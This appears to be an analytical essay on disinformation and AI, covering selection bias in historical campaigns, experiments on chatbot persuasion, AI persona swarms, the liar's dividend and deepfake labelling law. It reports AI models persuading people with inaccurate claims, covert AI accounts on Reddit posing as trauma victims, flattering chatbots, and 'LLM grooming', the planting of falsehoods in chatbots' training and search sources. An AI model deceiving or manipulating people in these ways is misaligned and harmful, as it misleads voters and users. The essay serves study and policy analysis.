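*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast and kept their workers under tight control, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries for labour repression from 1 to 4. In East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth rates. In a much wider sample that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

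Histories of disinformation leave out a great many failures. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968, told Rid that there were more than ten thousand operations during the Cold War. That is one man's estimate, but most of those operations are certainly forgotten. In *Playing Ourselves*, a review of Rid's history of active measures, pmjuul concludes that the history contains only a handful of successes. Rid cautions that some of the forgotten operations were among the most successful, so a missing record does not prove failure.

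Suppose there were 1,000 campaigns, ten of them had large effects, and nine of those ten had a trusted speaker. A historian who studied only the ten would conclude that the speaker was crucial. Whether that is right depends on how many of the 990 failures also had a trusted speaker.

| | Failures with a trusted speaker | Success rate with one | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most failures had one | 891 of 990 | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
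| Few failures had one | 91 of 990 | 9 of 100 (9%) | 1 of 900 (0.1%) |

The ten successes look the same in both rows. In the first row, having a trusted speaker makes no difference to a campaign's chance of success. In the second, a campaign with a trusted speaker is about 80 times as likely to succeed, though it still fails 91% of the time.

Comparing old campaigns with new ones has the same problem. Suppose 1% of campaigns succeed in every period, and someone compares ten old successes with ten recent campaigns that happened to get attention. The chance that none of the recent ten succeeded is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Disinformation would then seem to have become harmless, even though its success rate had not changed.

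This overstates the bias a little, because successful campaigns tend to attract attention. Reporters have looked hard for a deepfake that swung an election or started a war, and would probably have noticed an obvious one. But success may be so rare that nobody should expect an example yet. If ten of Bittman's ten thousand operations had large effects, a success rate of one in a thousand, we would expect about 0.15 successes among the 147 incidents involving AI that the EU recorded in 2025. An incident isn't quite the same as an operation, but the absence of a disaster among so few is weak evidence that AI campaigns are safe.

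### Effects that take years to appear

The older campaigns have also had more time to do harm. The fake image of the pope in a puffer jacket is less than four years old. Three years after the tobacco companies' first advertisement, nobody could have measured its effect on smoking. An observer in 1988 would have concluded that the AIDS story had spread and been believed, but not that it had done harm, because Mbeki did not become president of South Africa until 1999.

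Time matters less for the other cases. The effects of RTLM, the Iraq claims, the stolen-election claim and the Springfield rumour were visible within months of the events they influenced, and sometimes within days. If a recent deepfake had started a war, we would probably know by now. Deepfakes could still be adding to a slow loss of trust, which Rid compares to melting ice. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) argues that AI is already creating a "crisis of authenticity and trust". That may be right, but trust in many institutions was falling long before 2022, and no one has separated AI's contribution from the older causes.

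### What the bias leaves standing

The finding about realism is the one least weakened by studying only successful campaigns. None of the eight had a convincing fake, and even one success without one is enough to show that it isn't necessary. The fake photo of the pope in a jacket shows that a convincing fake isn't sufficient either. A better fake could still improve a campaign's chances, but measuring by how much would require a sample that included failed campaigns.

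The evidence that trusted speakers matter is weaker, but it doesn't come only from famous successes. In Springfield, the rumour about pets spread locally first, and the bomb threats began only after Trump and Vance repeated it as national candidates. The town, the grievance and the story were the same before and after. But Trump and Vance also brought a vastly larger audience, so this comparison can't separate trust from reach. Reach alone isn't always enough, since the fake image of the pope's jacket spread widely and had very little effect.

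Lanoszka avoids the bias of studying only successful campaigns by examining the Baltic states, where disinformation ought to have worked. Russia aimed a long campaign at them after annexing Crimea in 2014, and one of them, Latvia, has a large Russian-speaking minority. Lanoszka found that the campaign had little impact, and argues that people discount what they hear from an adversary. The study is about alliances and armaments, so it doesn't rule out other effects, but it fits the idea that a sponsor without local standing struggles.

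No one knows how likely the next AI campaign is to matter. Estimating this would require a list of campaigns compiled without regard to how they turned out. The closest existing list is *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), which covers 78 foreign and 25 domestic campaigns by governments. It draws on press and research reports, so it omits campaigns that nobody detected, and it stops in early 2021, before the AI fakes began.

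## Whether AI could make later campaigns more consequential

Because there is no unbiased list of campaigns, the best way to judge what AI might do is to ask which steps in spreading a falsehood it would make easier. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) took this approach a few months after a fake image of the pope in a puffer jacket fooled people on Twitter, and concluded that fears about generative AI were "overblown".

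### The case against alarm

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so the much larger supply of falsehoods that many people feared from AI would have little effect. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could ever read, and most people want very few.

The second fear was that AI would make falsehoods more convincing. Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing pictures, but many propagandists used crude ones because they were good enough. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, which AI can also help. Because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

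The third fear was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that AI doesn't make it cheaper to get a message in front of someone, which is the expensive part, and that targeted political advertising has had small effects.

They admitted that most of their evidence came from rich democracies. They also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might befriend large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation.

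Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), wrote *Don't Panic (Yet)* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University after the 2024 elections. The paper found that the large effects people had predicted did not happen. It conceded that cheap, high-quality fakes help liars more than newsrooms, which have reputations to lose, but argued that the source of a claim matters more than its quality. An excerpt, *Generative AI and elections*, says that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user. AI can improve the video, but it can hardly make people trust whoever posts it. The older campaigns point to the same conclusion.

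The argument about quantity has held up best. AI has helped state operations such as DCWeekly publish more, but most still attract few readers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether they influence public opinion. The argument about quality has a gap because it mostly concerns better articles and pictures, while AI can also hold a conversation.

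### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest experiments on this are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a typical conversation moved people by about 9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained.

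The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the settings that increased the number of claims also tended to make the claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that combining all the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 16 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

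This doesn't mean the false claims were what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on support for candidates, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarise in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Trump. The conversations moved them by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views on it. In every country Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots that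 supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The best evidence on tailored messages comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. When GPT-4 had these details, it was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a human. GPT-4's advantage with personal details was not statistically significant on subjects people felt strongly about, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage there.

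Each version of the debate took place only 50 times. Hackenburg and colleagues' far larger experiments found that personalisation added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones, so the sceptics still seem to be right about personalisation.

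They look less right about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying more information. People could hardly tell when that information was wrong, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

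Five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable.

To be consequential, a campaign also has to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in another. The methods that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

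That last result is probably the most worrying, because the older campaigns often worked the same way. The Capitol rioters, for example, already supported Trump and needed a reason to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could talk anyone into violence.

### A paid participant and a distracted voter

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and gave the task their full attention. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, a difference of 2.9 points, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points. Real political advertisements typically shift vote choices by less than one point, according to Vargiu and Nai. Much of the gap between the laboratory and a real campaign therefore comes from two factors unrelated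 to AI, which are the participants' attention and the choice to ask about policies, on which people change their minds more easily than on how to vote.

Suppose a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day. The average effect across the electorate would be about a tenth of a point. Even if each point of agreement added a point to the campaign's vote, which is a generous assumption, this would matter only in an extremely close election, and the other side could use AI too.

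Voters may no longer need much luring into conversations with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this use aside as speculation in 2023. It has apparently begun, though nobody has measured its effect. Repeated conversations might also renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade.

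Conversational AI would therefore let a campaign engage people patiently and repeatedly, and it might help turn sympathisers into activists, but it would not provide a trusted speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that people knew belonged to a foreign government would presumably be even less persuasive, so its operator would have to hide the connection, as the KGB did.

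### Invented crowds

A single propagandist could also run thousands of AI personas that seem to agree with one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in January 2026, warns of this. Its 22 authors include former Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang and two of the researchers behind the 2025 persuasion experiments. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision.

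A swarm is dangerous because people treat agreement as evidence. If a hundred strangers independently reach the same view, it is reasonable to take that view more seriously. But if one operator wrote sixty of their posts, a reader who judges by the number of people who agree is counting one opinion sixty times. The AIDS story gained false agreement in this way when newspapers on three continents all repeated Jakob Segal's claims. A swarm would use invented neighbours instead of newspapers, so it would not need editors to cooperate.

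Schroeder and colleagues say these harms may happen, but there is little sign of them yet. In a follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found "no clear evidence" in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people working with AI tools to be the more immediate problem.

Posting in large volume achieves little on its own. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by a company that tracks influence operations, describes a new wave of Doppelganger activity that October. More than 1,000 fake accounts made an estimated 150,000 posts in three days, mostly by reposting other fake accounts without comment. The posts they promoted drew little authentic engagement, and X soon suspended many of the accounts. But this was old-fashioned spam, so it doesn't show how well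 more lifelike personas would do.

A better test took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for several months until early 2025, and posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators then made the experiment public, and the researchers decided not to publish. The participants were unpaid users of a real forum, which makes the result more troubling than one from a survey experiment. But unlike most voters, they had come to have their minds changed.

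Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how large a share of a group AI must be to lead it in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Over 40 rounds, people and AI agents paired up at random and tried to give matching descriptions of the same abstract shape. When AI made up an eighth of the group, the agents mostly adapted to the people. When it made up a third, the group found it harder to agree. When it made up three-quarters, the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape.

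The thresholds may be quite different in politics, because people have no political loyalties about an abstract shape and the agents were not trying to push a message. Still, the experiment suggests that a small forum would be much easier for a swarm to take over than a national debate.

A swarm might not need to persuade the public if it could mislead influential people about what the public thinks. Only about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and radio was still the most common source of news, according to the 2026 follow-up. That limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But many journalists, officials and politicians are online, and they may mistake what they see there for national opinion and repeat it on the radio. This is only a hypothesis so far, but it seems to me a more plausible way for a swarm to have a large effect than mass persuasion, because it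 would give the operator some of the access to decision-makers that Curveball had.

In the summer of 2025, an impostor used an AI imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact at least five people directly, including three foreign ministers. None of them is known to have been fooled. AI let the impostor sound like someone the targets trusted, but only until one of them checked with Rubio's office.

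### The liar's dividend

AI can also help guilty people dismiss real evidence, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. The false claim won back some support, and more than apologising or saying nothing did. It worked against written reports but mostly failed when people saw a video.

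The finding about video is reassuring but may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. If one incriminating video in a thousand is fake, a politician who blames AI is almost certainly lying, but the excuse becomes plausible if one in three is fake.

Simon, Altay and Mercier don't think people need AI to dismiss a real recording as fake. In 2017 Trump reportedly questioned whether the recording of his remarks about women was genuine, although he had apologised for the remarks the year before. They argue that a denial's success depends on whether people already trust the person making it.

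Recent cases mostly support them. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had taken their own pictures, so the claim was easy to disprove. In September 2025 he said a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, after his staff had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

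Private recordings are harder to verify because there are no other witnesses. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two recordings in which he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption were fabricated. Experts consulted by the magazine Rest of World thought one was genuine and could not tell whether the other was. He lost the finance ministry the following month despite his denial.

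Doubt about real footage may have contributed to a coup attempt in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months after a stroke when he appeared in a video at New Year 2019. He looked so stiff that opponents called it a deepfake, and some soldiers attempted the coup a week later. Later analysis found no good evidence of fakery. The soldiers cited the speech as a sign that Bongo was unfit to govern, so they might have attempted the coup even if everyone had accepted the video as real.

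Exploiting the liar's dividend requires much less than persuasion does. As the tobacco companies found, people who would rather not believe something only need a reason to doubt it. The possibility of AI fakes provides that reason, but the liar still needs an audience that wants to believe the denial. Popular politicians and governments, which already have most of what the older campaigns needed, are therefore best placed to benefit.

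### When the chatbot is the source

Chatbots have also become a source of news and practical information, and they can mislead people without anyone intending it. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on how to vote in the American midterms. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

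ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test from the month before, found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could seriously mislead a voter. Two of them gave the wrong date for the election. Mistakes like these could prevent people from voting, which would be an effect on behaviour, but nobody has counted how many people relied on a wrong answer. They are also misinformation, not disinformation, and there is no reason to expect them to favour one side.

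Other tests give a mixed picture:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
- The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.
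- A year later, NewsGuard and NPR tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by foreign states. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly rejected them and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse.

These tests used different questions and standards, so the percentages can't show whether chatbots are improving. The effect of using chatbots also depends on what people would otherwise have read. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election. People who used them to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

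The Pravda network's suspected purpose is to make chatbots repeat particular falsehoods, a tactic Schroeder and colleagues call "LLM grooming". The network's articles could end up in the text companies use to train their models, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test, in which only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions that few other sources covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources were available, and that the network had not corrupted them more generally.

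If so, grooming should work best on new or obscure subjects, before reliable sources have covered them. The KGB's story about HIV also began before anyone knew where the virus came from. Alethea warns that chatbots, especially xAI's Grok, could cite Doppelganger's fake articles because Google has already indexed them, though it does not claim to have seen this happen.

Getting a claim into a chatbot's answers is the only use of AI discussed here that could give a campaign a familiar speaker, which most failed campaigns lacked. People who have used a chatbot for months to fix spreadsheets and plan holidays may well believe its answers about a war. For an outsider, planting a claim there would be like planting one in a respected newspaper, but without having to fool an editor. But the outsider can't control the chatbot's answers, and the company that runs it could undo the work overnight by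 correcting them.

The company that owns the chatbot has far more control. In May 2025 Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the answers were so strange, but a slight, consistent slant would be much harder to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, since they decide which positions it will promote.

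RTLM's owners had a popular radio station before they used it to call for killing. Nobody has shown that an AI company has deliberately used its chatbot for a sustained disinformation campaign. People who doubt what one chatbot tells them can also easily ask another, though that protection would be weaker in a country where the government decides which chatbots people may use.

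## What policy should take from these cases

Lawmakers have responded to AI fakes mainly by requiring labels on them or restricting them around elections. Courts have blocked some of these laws, and even those still in force would have done little against the campaigns that caused the most harm. The older cases suggest other measures, such as making a campaign's sponsors hand over documents, which can work whether or not the campaign used AI.

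### The European labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that AI was used, in a way people can see or hear without special tools. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a knowledgeable person has reviewed it or an editor controls it.

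Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July but kept the August date for labelling, according to the law firm COBALT.

The Act exempts personal use from its labelling rule. Pablo Xavier, who made the fake image of the pope in a puffer jacket as a joke, would not have to label it, though Midjourney would have to mark the file. The exemption does not cover a contractor in Moscow who makes deepfakes for European audiences as a business, but the contractor is unlikely to obey the rule.

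### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

A watermark is a pattern, usually invisible, that an AI tool adds to a picture or recording. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that identifies the camera or program that made it and lists later edits. A screenshot does not include the original file's record, and propagandists who run a model on their own computers can often switch off both the watermark and the record.

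Platforms also lose this information. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The output carried standard provenance signals, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the files and commonly removed the signals after upload.

The researchers also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". In a sample of 400 posts they identified 43 deepfakes, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them. Forty-three is a small number, and they collected the posts within weeks of the new rule taking effect. Labelling had also improved since earlier audits. But for three years the EU's Digital Services Act had required the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and it suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to do so.

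When a file has no marks, a platform can use software that looks for other traces of AI. But because most posts are genuine, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones. If 1% of videos are fake and a detector is right 95% of the time about both real and fake videos, about five out of every six videos it flags will be genuine. YouTube introduced a new detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it applies. This allows honest creators to correct the system's mistakes, but it also allows dishonest ones to remove correct labels.

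People are not good at detecting deepfakes either. In the experiment *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after being warned that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% identified the single fake, and nearly half said more than one video was fake.

### American election laws in court

By August 2026, 29 American states had election deepfake laws in force, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban such deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the other states require disclosure. Courts had struck down the laws in California and Hawaii.

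California had passed two laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove the deepfakes after users reported them. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

The other law let anyone who received a deceptive election fake sue whoever posted it. Mendez struck that down too, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the robocall in Biden's voice as an example of the danger. But the law covered fakes that were "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects, whether or not they had harmed anyone, and did not cover flattering ones. He suggested that California could instead target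 false statements about when, where and how to vote, or falsehoods that actually interfere with voting.

A law that narrow would probably cover the New Hampshire robocall but few of the AI attack advertisements of 2026. That seems about right, because the robocall tried to keep people from voting by misleading them about the rules, and voters can judge an insulting cartoon for themselves. The law would also miss a realistic fake confession released two days before a vote, like the Slovak recording. The candidate it impersonated could still sue for defamation, but not in time to affect the election.

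A judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 on similar free-speech grounds (The Washington Times, 2026). In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). Three of the candidates complained under the state's deepfake law. A judge stopped officials from enforcing the law against the committee and the former legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Officials can still enforce it against everyone else.

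An appeals court has left Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes in place for now, without deciding whether it is constitutional. The court refused to suspend the ban because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### Whether labels change belief

Labels change what people believe, but less than lawmakers seem to assume. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a video in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different face. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment.

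| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| A reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| A statement that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group watched a version in which background noise drowned out the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific one, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. Even people who believed the warning often relied on the video.

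Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so these figures are rough. Participants may also have treated the video as a clue in a made-up story, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out. A voter who knows a politician's record has much more information to judge by. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which used a fake witness's accusation, also found that a specific warning only partly reduced the effect on people's judgements of guilt.

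The warnings also made people doubt the genuine recording, which would help a guilty politician. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the recording's rating from 2.18 to 1.49.

Labelling some posts can also make unlabelled ones more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which posts without a warning gained credibility when other posts had one, even after participants had learned how the labelling worked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result for AI labels, which reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images but also increased belief in false claims with ordinary images and reduced belief in true claims with AI images. If platforms label only a third of deepfakes, the labels may make the other two-thirds more convincing.

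Labels that warn of possible deception discourage sharing more than labels that only identify content as AI-generated, according to the same review. That makes sense, since both supporters and opponents of Ken Paxton could see that AI had made his video of James Talarico drawing in a Bible. But warning labels require someone to decide what is deceptive, which is much harder and more political than deciding what is synthetic.

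Telling people that they are talking to AI, which Article 50 also requires, may do even less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain AI notice did not significantly change how they saw the chatbot. Stronger warnings lowered their opinion of it but had little effect on its influence.

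### What these rules would have done in the older cases

None of these measures would have affected the tobacco campaign or RTLM, which did not depend on fake pictures or recordings. The AIDS story spread as text. Even if the KGB had written it with a chatbot, today's European rule on AI text would have exempted the newspapers that printed it, because they had editors.

A provenance record could have helped expose the Niger papers if Niger's government had signed its letters in a way that outsiders could check. But the CIA's weapons analysts didn't ask for copies for months, and even better technology wouldn't have helped them until they examined the papers.

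In other cases, provenance technology might have helped the liars. The Atlanta footage that Trump's allies used in 2020 was genuine, and a provenance record would have confirmed that without showing what was in the "suitcases". The Democratic emails that Russia stole in 2016 were also real. Mail servers had automatically signed some of them, and outsiders used the signatures to show that nobody had altered those emails. In Myanmar, however, a record of each photograph's location and date might have exposed the army's false captions, but only to people who checked.

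Labels would have worked best in one of the least harmful cases, the image of the pope's jacket, because many people didn't know it was fake and had no reason to want it to be real.

### Fraud and sexual images

The case for rules on AI fraud and sexual deepfakes doesn't depend on this evidence, because the harm is direct and there is usually an identifiable victim. In early 2024, for example, fraudsters used deepfakes of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong into sending them about $25 million.

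A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. By January 2026, 46 American states had laws on such material, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Since May 2026, a federal law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The EU went further on 2 December and banned AI systems that make such images.

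Courts have so far been more sympathetic to these rules. Minnesota banned AI tools that undress people in pictures, with only one legislator opposed, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (MPR News, 2026). One of the judge's reasons was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, but the judge also noted that the company did not dispute the state's interest in preventing such images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

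Legislators often discuss all deepfakes together. They shouldn't use the harm to these victims as evidence that deepfakes swing elections, or the weak evidence about elections as a reason to leave the victims unprotected.

### Exposing sponsors with evidence

When the State Department traced the AIDS story, it named newspapers and dates that anyone could check, and some editors printed corrections once they knew where the story had come from. Governments that discover a covert campaign should publish the same kind of evidence, but faster, since the story was four years old when the report came out.

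The faster a government blames someone for a fake, the less evidence it is likely to have, and a wrong accusation will make later ones less credible. Proving the case may also require intelligence agencies to reveal an informant or a method of surveillance. Ukraine partly avoided these problems by predicting a fake surrender video two weeks before one appeared, since such a warning doesn't have to identify who made the fake.

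Exposure can also help those behind a campaign. The Moscow contractors who ran Doppelganger used press coverage of their work to impress the officials who paid them. Investigators therefore have good reason to report how few people an operation reached and to check its claims of success before publishing them. They should still expose the operation, because editors and readers can't discount a sponsor's claims if they don't know the sponsor is involved.

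### Getting the internal documents

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies and Fox News to hand over messages that showed what they privately believed. No survey or outside investigation could have shown this so well. Legislatures can make such evidence easier to get by requiring companies to keep relevant records and by giving courts and regulators the power to demand them.

The most useful social media records show who saw what. Researchers still can't estimate how much violence the Burmese army's posts caused, partly because only Facebook has those records. The EU now gives researchers a legal right to some platform data, but Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts with their own software because the official research tools did not show which posts had AI labels. AI companies should also have to keep the instructions they give their chatbots, so that a court could find out whether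 someone had ordered a political slant.

Disclosure is slow and expensive. The tobacco papers came out more than forty years after the campaign began. Platform records also contain private information about users, which researchers could leak or governments could demand. Executives who expect a court to read their messages may write less down or delete more. The $2.75 million fine on Philip Morris for breaking an order to preserve documents was far too small to discourage a company of that size.

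### Checking before a large decision

Before the vote on Iraq, members of Congress needed to know that the claim about mobile germ factories rested almost entirely on one man whom no American had properly questioned. Officials who ask for a war, or any other decision that is hard to reverse, should have to say how many independent sources support each main claim, who has checked them and which experts disagree. They should report any disagreement next to the claim it concerns rather than in a section about something else.

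This should apply to courts and newsrooms too. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election without publishing enough evidence for voters to judge its decision. A journalist who gets an official to confirm an exile's story should ask whether the official heard it from the same exile.

All of this takes time, and in a real emergency, delay can kill people. A more discouraging objection is that American agencies already had analysts who doubted the uranium, the tubes and Curveball, and their doubts changed nothing because their superiors didn't want to hear them. In 2004 Congress passed a law that requires the agencies to consider alternative explanations, but a president can still ignore them. The rule is more likely to work if legislators refuse to vote until they have the answers.

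### Rules for stolen documents

In 2016, newspapers published a great deal of what Russia stole from the Democrats and said too little about why it had reached them. Editors could agree on a few rules before the next theft. They should verify each document, publish only what would deserve coverage if it had arrived some other way, and tell readers near the top of the story who probably stole it and why. They should also not lead the news with stolen material merely because the thief has just released it.

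Refusing outright to use stolen material would be a mistake. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson said its leaked papers were stolen. The files that revealed how Doppelganger's contractors impressed their sponsors were presumably stolen too. In both cases the public learned something important about people who were deceiving it.

Rules for newspapers also don't bind anyone else. Several news organisations declined to publish the Trump campaign documents that Iranian hackers offered them in 2024, but an independent journalist later published one. The news organisations' restraint still limited its coverage. But editors who hold back a true story that hurts one candidate will look partisan, and in some cases they will be.

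### Moderators who can read the posts

Facebook had two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015, and said it had about 100 by the end of 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled. Companies should hire people who can read a country's languages before a crisis begins there, especially where there is a history of ethnic violence. Regulators could require large platforms to publish how many reviewers and users they have in each language, which would at least show the worst gaps.

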